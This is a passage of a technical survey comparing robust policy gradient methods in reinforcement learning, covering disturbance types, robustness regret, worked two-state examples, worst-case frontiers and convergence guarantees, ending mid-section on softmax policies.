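# Robust policy gradient methods compared: adversarial training, domain randomisation and search among near-optimal policies

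## Policy gradients and the disturbances a trained policy may meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Policy gradient methods represent the agent's behaviour, called its policy, as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and shift the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator, whose sensors, motors and physics never quite match those of the real robot. Robust policy gradient methods change the training so that the policy still performs well when the match is poor. This problem remains open. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, found that current algorithms often fell short on hard tasks even when a disturbance affected only one part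 of the interaction between agent and environment.

### The task, the policy and the return

Suppose a wheeled inspection robot drives along a narrow raised walkway with a drop on either side. Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states $X$, a set of actions $U$, transition probabilities $P(y \mid x,u)$ for reaching state $y$ after action $u$ in state $x$, a reward $R(x,u,y)$ for that step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

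To keep the arithmetic simple, let the robot have three states: left half of the walkway, right half, and fallen. It can steer left or right. Steering away from the nearer edge moves it into the other half, and steering towards that edge makes it fall. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the walkway and nothing after a fall.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(x,u)$ of taking action $u$ in state $x$. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Three functions then describe how good a policy is:

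- The value function $V^\pi(x)$ is the expected discounted return from state $x$ when the agent follows $\pi$.
- The Q-function $Q^\pi(x,u)$ is the expected discounted return when the agent takes action $u$ in $x$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards: $Q^\pi(x,u) = \sum_y P(y \mid x,u)\,[R(x,u,y) + \gamma V^\pi(y)]$.
- The advantage $A^\pi(x,u) = Q^\pi(x,u) - V^\pi(x)$ compares one action with the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

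Suppose the robot always steers away from the nearer edge. It zigzags for ever, and its value in either half is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Steering left from the left half earns 1 and ends the run, so the Q-value of that action is 1 and its advantage is $1 - 100 = -99$. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy to increase $J(\pi)$, the average of $V^\pi$ over the possible starting states.

### Why the gradient needs no model of the dynamics

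Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved what later authors call the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_{x} d^{\pi}(x) \sum_{u} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x,u)\, Q^{\pi}(x,u)$$

Here $d^\pi(x)$ measures how often the agent visits state $x$, with later visits discounted. The formula raises the probability of an action in proportion to its Q-value and gives more weight to states the agent visits often.

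The formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, even though new parameters change both how the robot steers in a given spot and, through $P$, which spots it reaches. The lecture notes *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* show why by starting from the probability of a whole run. This is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in the sum do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero and only the derivatives of $\log \pi_\theta$ remain. The program can compute those from its own network. Everything else in the formula is an average that it can estimate by letting the robot drive and recording what happens.

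So the algorithm can improve the robot's policy without any equation for friction or mass. The dynamics still affect the result, because they generate the recorded runs. $J$ is an average over one environment with one set of sensors, and following its gradient fits the policy to that environment.

### Actor-critic training, A2C and PPO

The simplest estimate of $Q^\pi(x,u)$ is the return that the robot collects after taking $u$ in $x$, which Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm uses. This estimate is right on average but varies widely from run to run. Subtracting a baseline, which is any quantity that depends only on the state, can reduce the variation without biasing the gradient estimate. The baseline cancels out of the expected gradient because the action probabilities in a state sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero. An estimate of $V^\pi(x)$ is a good baseline, and subtracting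 it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. Actor-critic training therefore learns both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of the value function, called the critic. The algorithm fits the critic to the observed rewards and uses it to judge whether each action turned out better or worse than usual.

Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, is a fairly direct implementation of the policy gradient. It is based on A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A3C runs many copies of the agent, each in its own copy of the environment. Each agent acts for up to a fixed number of steps, then estimates the advantage of each action it took as the discounted rewards over the next $k$ steps, plus $\gamma^k V(x_{t+k})$ for later rewards, minus $V(x_t)$. Agents in different parts of the environment produce less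 similar updates, which steadies learning. An entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions, discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. In A3C, each agent updates the shared parameters whenever it is ready. A2C makes these updates synchronous, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it performed as well as A3C or better.

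Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the subject of that same work, addresses a waste in this scheme. A standard policy gradient method uses each batch of experience for one update and throws it away, because repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO makes reuse workable by limiting what an update can gain from moving far. Let $w_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(x_t,u_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t,u_t)$ be the ratio between the new and old probability of the action taken at step $t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises

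$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(w_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t(\theta),\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective and raising it to 1.5 adds nothing. If the advantage is $-1$ and the ratio has already drifted up to 1.5, the minimum picks the unclipped value of $-1.5$, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back down. Taking the minimum thus ignores a large change when it would flatter the policy and counts it when it hurts. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $c = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with no limit at all. They describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound, but the pessimism concerns the size of an update. Nothing in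 it refers to a faulty sensor or a slippery floor.

### Four places where a disturbance can enter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that observations, actions, transition dynamics and rewards can each be uncertain. A disturbance in any of these may be random, like sensor noise, or adversarial, meaning chosen to do the most harm within stated limits.

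**Observations.** A disturbance can make the policy's reading of the state wrong without changing the state itself. For example, if a range sensor slips in its mount, the robot may be in the left half but get a reading that puts it in the right half. The policy then steers left, and the robot goes over the edge. The wheels still carry out the command, the physics is the same as in training, and the next state and any reward depend on where the robot really is. Zhang and colleagues describe a car that plans its route from faulty GPS coordinates and drives into a wall.

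**Actions.** In this case the sensor works and the agent can tell which half it is in, but the wheels do something other than what it chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models this in two ways. In the first, a different action replaces the chosen one with probability $\alpha$, which resembles a sudden shove. In the second, the executed action is a blend, $(1-\alpha)u + \alpha\bar{u}$, of the agent's choice $u$ and an interfering action $\bar{u}$, which resembles a constant force on the robot. The agent is not told that its action was changed, but its next reading correctly shows where it ended up.

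**Dynamics.** Here the sensor readings are correct and the wheels carry out each command, but the same command from the same spot leads somewhere else because the walkway is wet or the robot carries a heavier load. The agent sees its true state at every step, but not the altered friction or mass. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that such parameters can change without any sign of it in the state. Robust MDP theory handles this with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition models that might be the real one, and seeks the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), for instance, includes every transition distribution within a fixed distance of the nominal one, and lets the reward distributions vary within a similar limit.

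**Rewards.** During training, a faulty counter sometimes logs 0 for a step whose true reward is 1. The agent still sees its true state, its actions are carried out as chosen, and the walkway behaves normally. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes such errors with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that one reward level is recorded as another. In the formulation of *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024), the agent should still maximise the true return, although it receives only the perturbed rewards. These errors affect learning, but a finished policy takes only states as input, so a counter that breaks after deployment does not change how the robot moves. If the operator changes the true reward, for example by rewarding speed, the task itself changes, and Gu and colleagues class this with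 changes to the environment.

These categories overlap. Tessler and colleagues observe that a heavier robot behaves much like one with a force pushing against it, so the same fault can count as a change in dynamics or as interference with actions. They also prove that their replacement model is a special case of a robust MDP whose uncertainty set mixes the original transitions with those that an adversary's actions would produce. Observation faults fit this theory less well, because an agent in a robust MDP observes its true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the framework better suited to altered masses and lengths than to faulty sensors.

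### The noise kernel and the disturbed policy

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, focus on faults in the agent's observations. They model these with a noise kernel $T$, where $T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent observes state $y$ when the true state is $x$. The kernel can also describe an adversary who always shows the same false state $y$ in place of $x$, by setting $T(y \mid x) = 1$.

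When a policy acts on noisy readings, its behaviour in the true state becomes a mixture. The disturbed policy gives the resulting probabilities:

$$\langle \pi, T\rangle(x,u) = \sum_{y} \pi(y,u)\,T(y \mid x)$$

The probability that the disturbed policy takes action $u$ is the sum, over every possible reading $y$, of the chance of that reading times the probability that the undisturbed policy responds to it with $u$. In the left half, the undisturbed policy steers right with probability 1. If the robot's sensor reports the wrong half once in a hundred steps, the disturbed policy steers right there with probability $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$, and steers left, over the edge, with probability 0.01. The disturbance doesn't change the network's parameters. The disturbed policy describes the behaviour that an observer who knew the robot's true position would record.

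The formula assumes that the policy is memoryless, meaning it cannot compare a reading with earlier ones, and that the noise is drawn anew at each step. A sensor that sticks for a minute would need a richer model because its errors persist across steps. Under these assumptions, the disturbed policy is itself an ordinary policy in the original MDP, so it has a value function and an expected return.

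The nominal return of a policy is its expected discounted reward in the undisturbed training task, $J(\pi)$. Its disturbed return is its expected discounted reward under a stated disturbance, which for observation noise is $J(\langle \pi, T\rangle)$. The robot's nominal return is 100. If one reading in a hundred is false, the robot survives each step with probability 0.99, and its disturbed return is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. If five in a hundred are false, the disturbed return is about 17. A disturbed return therefore means little unless the disturbance is specified, and neither does the gap between the two returns, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the robustness regret.

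When a disturbance affects actions or dynamics, the disturbed return is the expected reward of the unchanged policy in an altered environment. If the steering reverses one command in a hundred, the robot again scores about 50, even though every reading it gets is correct. The two robots need different repairs despite having the same score. Gu and colleagues write that robust agents still fail in practice partly because their designers typically prepared them for a single type of disturbance.

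Adversarial training exposes the agent to disturbances chosen to lower its return. Domain randomisation samples simulator settings or noise from a chosen distribution and trains the agent to do well on average across the samples. Search among near-optimal policies first secures a nominal return close to the best attainable, then looks for the most robust policy among those that reach it. Its main example is the Lexicographically Robust Policy Gradient (LRPG) of Jarne Ornia and colleagues.

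## What robustness costs in reward

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) write that robustness matters, "but not at any price", in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, an earlier version of their work on LRPG. They expect that a formal guarantee of robustness will usually move a policy away from the optimum of the undisturbed task. How much reward is lost depends on the task and on what the designer means by "robust", because a policy can do well under one common definition and badly under another.

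### Regret, disturbed return and worst-case return

The robustness regret, the gap between a policy's nominal and disturbed returns, is written

$$\rho(\pi, T) = J(\pi) - J(\langle \pi, T\rangle)$$

For the walkway robot with one false reading in a hundred, it is about 50. A designer who minimises regret wants the robot to do as well in the field as it did in training. Another designer may care only about the reward the robot collects in the field, which is the disturbed return $J(\langle \pi, T\rangle)$.

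Someone worried about sabotage or rare disasters may want a high worst-case return, which is the lowest return the policy can get when an adversary chooses every reading from a permitted range. Zhang and colleagues analyse this quantity. If the adversary may report either half of the walkway, the robot's worst-case return is 1, because the first false reading sends it over the edge.

A policy can have low regret and still perform badly. Suppose the robot ignores its sensor and chooses each action by tossing a coin. No sensor fault can change what it does, so its regret is zero under every noise kernel. But it falls after two steps on average, for a return of $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.5)$, or about 2. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy constant if it has the same action probabilities in every state, and they prove that every constant policy has zero regret. This is because the disturbed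 policy averages the action probabilities over possible readings, and averaging identical probabilities leaves them unchanged.

Another odd consequence of their definition is that it labels policies "maximally robust" even when noise improves them. They call a policy $\kappa$-robust if its regret is at most $\kappa$, and maximally robust if its regret is at most zero. For example, a robot that always steers towards the nearer edge falls immediately with a perfect sensor and earns 1. With one false reading in a hundred, it occasionally steers the right way by mistake and earns about 1.01. Its regret is about −0.01, so it counts as maximally robust.

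Something similar happens with trained agents. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary. The robot averaged 2,101 points when undisturbed and 3,156 under one of the attacks meant to lower its score.

An optimal policy never has negative regret, because its disturbed version is also a policy in the same task and so cannot earn more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues want policies that earn the same with and without noise, and LRPG works towards this by pulling a policy towards its own disturbed version. Negative regret is therefore more of a problem for the definition than for the algorithm.

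Other works measure the loss against an adversary. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the "robustness gap" as a state's nominal value minus its value under the strongest adversary. Li, Lv and colleagues express the loss as a percentage of the nominal return. A coin-tossing robot gets a perfect score on both measures, for the same reason that its regret is zero.

### Three tasks with two states

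Three small tasks, constructed for this comparison, show how much the targets can differ. Each has two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two actions. At every step, each state occurs with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier actions. With probability 0.2, noise makes the agent observe the other state. All figures are average rewards per step, and dividing them by $1-\gamma$ gives discounted returns.

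Any memoryless policy here is defined by $p$, the probability that the agent takes the first action after reading $x_1$, and $q$, the same probability after reading $x_2$. Under the noise, the agent takes the first action with probability $0.8p + 0.2q$ in $x_1$ and $0.2p + 0.8q$ in $x_2$. In the worst case, an adversary can show the agent either state at any time, so it can hold the probability of the first action at any value between $p$ and $q$, inclusive.

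### Example A: robustness for free

Only $u_1$ in $x_1$ pays, and it pays 10. Since $x_1$ comes up half the time, the returns are:

- nominal: $5p$
- disturbed: $5(0.8p + 0.2q) = 4p + q$
- worst case: $5\min(p,q)$

Without noise, every policy with $p = 1$ is optimal and earns 5, whatever it does in $x_2$. Under noise, an agent that plays $u_2$ when it reads $x_2$ loses the reward whenever $x_1$ looks like $x_2$, so it earns 4. An agent that plays $u_1$ there still earns 5, even against the adversary, so the designer gets robustness without giving up any nominal return.

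Ordinary policy gradient training does not favour the better of these policies. Both actions in $x_2$ have an advantage of zero, so in a policy that stores separate probabilities for each state, the expected gradient leaves $q$ unchanged. An entropy bonus would pull $q$ towards one half, where the disturbed return is 4.5. A search among near-optimal policies can find the better ones even with a tolerance of zero.

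A larger tolerance can do harm here if the search minimises regret even below zero. The regret is the nominal return minus the disturbed return, $5p - (4p + q) = p - q$. With a tolerance of 1, the agent may lower $p$ to 0.8 while keeping $q$ at 1, which reduces its regret to −0.2. Its nominal return is then 4 and its disturbed return 4.2, although a policy that earns 5 in both conditions was available.

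### Example B: lower regret and lower reward

Now $u_1$ pays 10 in $x_1$ and $u_2$ pays 10 in $x_2$, so the agent must tell the states apart. Write $d = p - q$ for how strongly its behaviour depends on the reading. In $x_1$ it earns $10p$ and in $x_2$ it earns $10(1-q)$, which average to $5 + 5d$. Substituting the disturbed probabilities gives

$$5(0.8p + 0.2q) + 5(1 - 0.2p - 0.8q) = 5 + 3d$$

The adversary can reduce the probability of the right action to $\min(p,q)$ in $x_1$ and $1 - \max(p,q)$ in $x_2$. The worst-case return is therefore $5 - 5|d|$.

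The optimal policy has $d = 1$. It earns 10 without noise, 8 with noise and 0 against the adversary, which always shows the wrong state. Worst-case reward is highest at $d = 0$, where the agent ignores its sensor and earns 5 in all three conditions.

The regret is $2d$. With a tolerance of 1, the nominal return must be at least 9, so $d$ can fall no lower than 0.8. An agent reaches this limit by taking the indicated action nine times in ten. Its regret drops from 2 to 1.6, but its disturbed return also drops, from 8 to 7.4, and its worst-case return rises only to 1. The agent now behaves more consistently across the two conditions because it does worse in both. Even with the noise, the reading is right four times in five, so the agent does best by always following it.

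### Example C: a small sacrifice that pays

Call the actions "fast" and "slow". Fast pays 10 in $x_1$ and −50 in $x_2$, and slow pays 8 in both. With $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of going fast, going fast gains 2 over slow in $x_1$ and loses 58 in $x_2$. Half of each gives a nominal return of $8 + p - 29q$. Under noise this becomes

$$8 + (0.8p + 0.2q) - 29(0.2p + 0.8q) = 8 - 5p - 23q$$

and against the adversary it becomes $8 + \min(p,q) - 29\max(p,q)$.

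The optimal policy goes fast only on reading $x_1$. It earns 9 nominally, 3 under noise and −21 in the worst case. Always going slow earns 8 in all three conditions, so it gives up one point of nominal return and gains five under noise. The regret, or the return lost to noise, is $6(p - q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of going fast on readings $x_1$ and $x_2$. If a loss of up to 0.5 in nominal return is tolerated, the least-regret policy goes fast on half of its $x_1$ readings and never on reading $x_2$. It earns 8.5 nominally, 5.5 under noise and −6.5 in the worst case.

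| Example | Policy | Nominal | Disturbed | Regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $u_1$ in $x_1$, $u_2$ in $x_2$ | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A | always $u_1$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | optimal | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | least regret, tolerance 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| B | ignore the sensor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | optimal | 9 | 3 | 6 | −21 |
| C | least regret, tolerance 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 | −6.5 |
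| C | always slow | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

### When giving up nominal return pays off

By the definition of regret, the disturbed return equals the nominal return minus the regret. Giving up nominal return therefore helps under noise only if the regret falls by more than the amount given up. Examples B and C come out so differently because each point given up lowers the regret by only 0.4 points in B, which reduces the disturbed return, but by 6 points in C, which raises it.

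The trade-off between reward and robustness also depends on how often the sensor errs. If the noise swaps the state with probability $s$, going fast when the sensor reads $x_1$ in example C changes the disturbed return by $1 - 30s$, which is positive when $s$ is below 1/30. With a 1% error rate, the optimal policy still earns 8.7 under noise and beats always going slow. Its worst-case return is −21 at any error rate, because the adversary does not rely on chance sensor errors. A designer who does not know the real noise kernel therefore cannot determine the best compromise from the rewards alone.

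The least-regret policy's disturbed return can fall below that of the optimal policy by at most the tolerance, because the least-regret policy gives up at most that much nominal return and its regret is no higher than the optimal policy's. In example B, the lower limit is $8 - 1 = 7$, and the policy earns 7.4. This bound holds when the designer measures regret against the noise that the agent will actually meet, but a design kernel may differ from that noise.

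### The frontier between nominal and worst-case reward

Choosing a tolerance in advance means guessing how much robustness a given loss of reward will bring. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed computing every efficient compromise and letting the decision maker choose among them. They list four drawbacks of planning only for the worst case. It can produce a policy that is mediocre under every possible model, and the result depends heavily on an uncertainty set that designers often choose ad hoc. It also gives no special weight to the nominal estimates, which may be close to the truth. Finally, optimising only for the worst case may sharply reduce nominal performance.

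Their disturbance is uncertainty about the rewards rather than a faulty sensor. The agent sees its true state but knows each reward only as a nominal estimate within a range. They trade off the expected reward under the nominal estimates, $P(\pi)$, against the lowest expected reward over all rewards in the range, $R(\pi)$.

A policy is Pareto efficient if no policy with the same worst-case reward has a higher nominal reward. Xu and Mannor prove that each efficient policy maximises the weighted sum

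$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi)$$

for some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the other direction, any policy that maximises the sum for a weight strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient. When only the rewards are uncertain, they can write the problem as a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. Their algorithm solves it for $\lambda = 0$ and then moves from one corner of the feasible region to the next as $\lambda$ rises. The number of steps is finite. It can be exponential in theory, though Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

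The best weighted sum is a continuous, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$, so the frontier is a chain of straight segments. Along this chain, the first reductions in nominal reward give the most protection and later ones give less.

Xu and Mannor illustrate this with a machine whose running cost rises with wear and is known only within a range. At each stage, the operator can replace the machine or keep it running. The policy with the lowest nominal cost averages about 16.8 nominally and 29.3 in the worst case. The fully protected policy, at the other end of the frontier, has a nominal cost of about 18.8 and a worst-case cost of about 25.7. Full protection thus raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by roughly 12% each.

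They then drew the running costs at random 300 times for each policy on the frontier. A decision maker who cared only about the average did best near the nominal end, while one who gave extra weight to large deviations did better with some protection. In Example B, too, the optimal policy has the highest average return under noise but the lowest worst-case return.

The frontiers in examples B and C are each a single straight segment, so maximising a weighted sum nearly always selects one of the two ends. In example B, it selects the sensor-ignoring policy if the weight on nominal return is below one half and the optimal policy if it is above. In example C, the switch happens at a weight of 29/30. A tolerance can select a point in between, such as the policy that earns 8.5 and −6.5.

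The method becomes harder to use when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. Xu and Mannor give a small example in which a run passes through one of two places with equal probability:

- From the first place, the nominal model leads to a reward of 10, while the worst model leads to a junction.
- From the second place, both models lead to the junction.
- At the junction, the agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst.

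With equal weights, an agent that came through the second place should gamble, because $8 + 4$ is more than $5 + 5$. An agent that came through the first place reaches the junction only if the worst model is true, so its nominal reward is 10 whatever it does there. It should take the safe action, because a worst-case reward of 5 is better than 4. The best action at the junction therefore depends on the route, which a memoryless policy cannot take into account. Policies that depend on the whole history can, but they are in general intractable to compute.

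### Can the optimal policy already be the most robust one?

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail when an adversary chooses the observations. In Example B, always playing $u_1$ against the adversary earns 10 in $x_1$ and nothing in $x_2$, and always playing $u_2$ does the reverse, so no single policy is best from both starting states. Tossing a coin earns 5 in each state, and no deterministic policy earns at least 5 in both.

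Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such conflicts are rare. Their consistency assumption requires that every state the adversary may show in place of the true state has exactly the same optimal actions as the true state. Under this assumption, they prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the strongest adversary, from every state.

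If all permitted readings call for the same action, an agent that follows the optimal policy acts correctly whichever reading it gets. Its worst-case return then equals its nominal return, which no policy's worst-case return can exceed. The formal proof is more involved because the operator that Li and colleagues use to compute values under attack is not a contraction. Repeatedly applying a contraction always leads to a single solution. Without that guarantee, they had to show by other means that $Q^*$ solves the equation.

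Example B violates the assumption because the optimal action is $u_1$ in $x_1$ and $u_2$ in $x_2$, and the adversary may show one state in place of the other. In the worst case, the optimal policy earns 0 while choosing between the actions by coin toss earns 5, so the optimal policy is not the most robust one. Example C also violates the assumption, since fast is optimal in $x_1$ and slow in $x_2$.

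Example A also violates the assumption, because its two states have different sets of optimal actions. Only $u_1$ is optimal in $x_1$, while both actions are optimal in $x_2$. Yet always playing $u_1$ is both optimal and perfectly robust. The assumption is therefore sufficient for the two goals to coincide, but stronger than necessary. It is enough that, for every reading, the agent can choose an action that is optimal in every true state that could have produced that reading.

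In their extension, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the assumption into the definition of the adversary, which may only show states with the same optimal actions as the true state. The theorem then holds in every task. In example B, however, this adversary can only show the true state, so the theorem applies only because the definition excludes the harmful disturbance.

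### How rare are the exceptions?

The result's practical value depends on how many states break the condition. Li and colleagues study continuous state spaces with $d$ dimensions and readings off by at most a distance $\delta$. They show that every state that breaks the condition lies within $\delta$ of a state where several actions tie for best or where a jump in $Q^*$ changes the best action. They call both kinds of state rare in complex tasks and estimate that these exceptions take up a volume of about $\delta^d$, which is tiny when $d$ is large.

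That estimate is too optimistic for most tasks. The 2024 proof assumes that $Q^*$ is continuous and that only finitely many states are tied. If $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can change only across a border of tied states. In two or more dimensions, finitely many points cannot form a border between two regions of a connected space. The proof therefore covers only tasks in which one action is optimal everywhere, so the agent does not need a sensor.

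A realistic border is a line or a surface, and the exceptions form a band around it. Suppose the walkway is 100 cm wide and the robot now measures its position to within 5 cm. A false reading can reverse the best steering command within 5 cm of the centre line, a band that covers a tenth of the width. If the state also includes speed and battery charge, and the command still changes at the centre line, the band still fills a tenth of the space. Halving the sensor error halves the band, whereas the $\delta^d$ estimate would predict that it shrinks to an eighth in this three-dimensional space.

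A better argument that the exceptions matter little is that the competing actions near a border of ties are almost equally good, so confusing them loses little reward. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an action that is best at the false reading falls short of the best action in the true state by at most $2L\delta$. Over a discounted run, the optimal policy therefore loses at most $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to any adversary. Where values change smoothly and sensors are accurate, optimality and robustness nearly coincide even though some states break the condition. The danger is in tasks like B and C, where states that call for different actions look alike and the wrong action loses a lot of reward.

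### Why trained agents are fragile anyway

Even if optimal policies are often robust, agents trained for reward alone fail under tiny disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Standard Q-learning, which learns a Q-function and chooses the action with the highest Q-value, keeps the average error small. A function can be accurate on average and still be wrong in thin regions scattered throughout the state space. The agent rarely enters these regions on its own, so its nominal return is high, but an adversary can find one near almost any state. Li and colleagues construct a task where this happens and show that, in the same task, a small maximum error confines the vulnerable states to a narrow region.

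They tested the explanation on four Atari games by training agents with different error measures and then altering each pixel by at most one grey level in 255. In *RoadRunner*, the agent trained on average error scored 43,795 undisturbed and 0 under attack. The agent trained on an approximation of the maximum error scored 49,500 undisturbed and 48,230 under attack. This is good evidence that the fragility came from training and that removing it need not reduce reward. However, a change of one grey level rarely changes the best move, so the games stay close to the conditions of the theorem. The tests provide little evidence about disturbances large enough to make two different situations look the same.

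The 2025 extension applies the same reasoning to policy gradient methods, including PPO, whose objectives also average over states. Even where the theorem holds, gradient training may not reach the policy that is both optimal and robust. Li, Lv and colleagues constructed a task with two states and two actions in which adversarial training can settle on a robust policy with a much lower undisturbed return than standard training achieves. On four simulated robots, the undisturbed returns of their adversarially trained policies were 32% to 72% lower than those of the standard ones. They attribute the loss to the strongest adversary, which creates extra points where the gradient vanishes and training stalls.

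## What standard policy gradient guarantees, and what robust variants keep

Ordinary policy gradient training can stall where the gradient vanishes, but theorists have proved that on some tasks it reaches the best policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues claim that robust methods lose these guarantees. This is true for nominal return, but some robust methods have their own guarantees for worst-case return.

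### What it means to converge

The weakest useful guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, a policy that no small change improves to first order. This policy may be the best one or a local optimum far below it. Guaranteed convergence to a global optimum rules out the second case, but the algorithm may still need an impractical number of updates. A convergence rate bounds the number of updates needed to get within $\Delta$ of the best value. Halving $\Delta$ doubles the bound if it is proportional to $1/\Delta$, but multiplies it by 16 if it is proportional to $1/\Delta^4$.

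Expected return is difficult to maximise because a mixture of two good policies can be worse than either. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) explain that most researchers therefore expected policy gradient methods to reach only a stationary point. The paper identifies structural properties, shared by several classic control problems, that make every stationary point globally optimal. Under stronger conditions, the objective also satisfies gradient domination, which gives a convergence rate.

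Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved global convergence for tabular policies in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). A tabular policy has separate parameters for every state, so it can represent the optimal policy exactly.

### Gradient domination

An objective has gradient domination if a near-zero gradient implies a near-optimal value. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the standard version for a tabular MDP in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Written for rewards, with the action probabilities themselves as the parameters, it is

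$$J^* - J(\pi) \le D\,\max_{\pi'} \sum_{x,u} \big(\pi'(x,u) - \pi(x,u)\big)\,\frac{\partial J(\pi)}{\partial \pi(x,u)}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_x \mu(x)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best attainable return and $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a run starts in state $x$. The maximum on the right is the largest gain predicted from the gradient for moving to any other policy. If it is zero, the left side must also be zero, so the policy is optimal.

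The proof compares two weighted sums. The gap between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the current one equals

$$J^* - J(\pi) = \sum_x d^{\pi^*}(x) \sum_u \pi^*(x,u)\,A^\pi(x,u)$$

so a suboptimal policy must leave a positive advantage unused in some state that the optimal policy visits. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by $d^\pi(x)$, how often the current policy visits each state. Discounted visits to a state total at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ under any policy and at least $\mu(x)$ under the current one. The ratio of the two weights therefore never exceeds $D$.

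For the walkway robot, $D$ is 300 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and runs start equally often in each of its three states. If the gain predicted from the gradient is at most 0.01, the policy is within 3 points of the best. In a task with a million states and the same $\gamma$, at least one state has a starting probability of a millionth or less, so $D$ is at least 100 million and the bound is too loose to be useful unless the gradient is tiny.

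### Why training must reach every state

The bound is infinite if some state is never a starting state. A small task shows what can go wrong. An agent chooses A or B, then chooses again, knowing its first choice. Choosing A twice earns 1, choosing B twice earns 0.5, and choosing one of each earns nothing, with no discounting.

Suppose the agent always chooses B and every run starts at the first choice. It earns 0.5. Choosing A first looks worse, because the agent would then choose B and earn nothing. Because the agent never visits the state after A, the gradient for its choice there is zero, and training stalls at half the best return.

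Now suppose a tenth of the runs start in the state after A and another tenth in the state after B. In the state after A, choosing A earns 1 and choosing B earns nothing, so the gradient raises the probability of choosing A there. Once this probability passes one half, A also becomes the better first choice, and the agent moves towards the optimal policy.

Kitamura and colleagues note that global convergence requires a coverage condition of this kind. An engineer can often meet it in a simulator, where runs can start in any state, but with a physical robot the useful starting states may be dangerous to enter.

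### Softmax policies and neural networks

Most policies with a finite set of actions use a softmax, which turns a score $\theta_{x,u}$ for each action into a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_{x,u}}$. This gives every action a positive probability, but it can make learning very slow.

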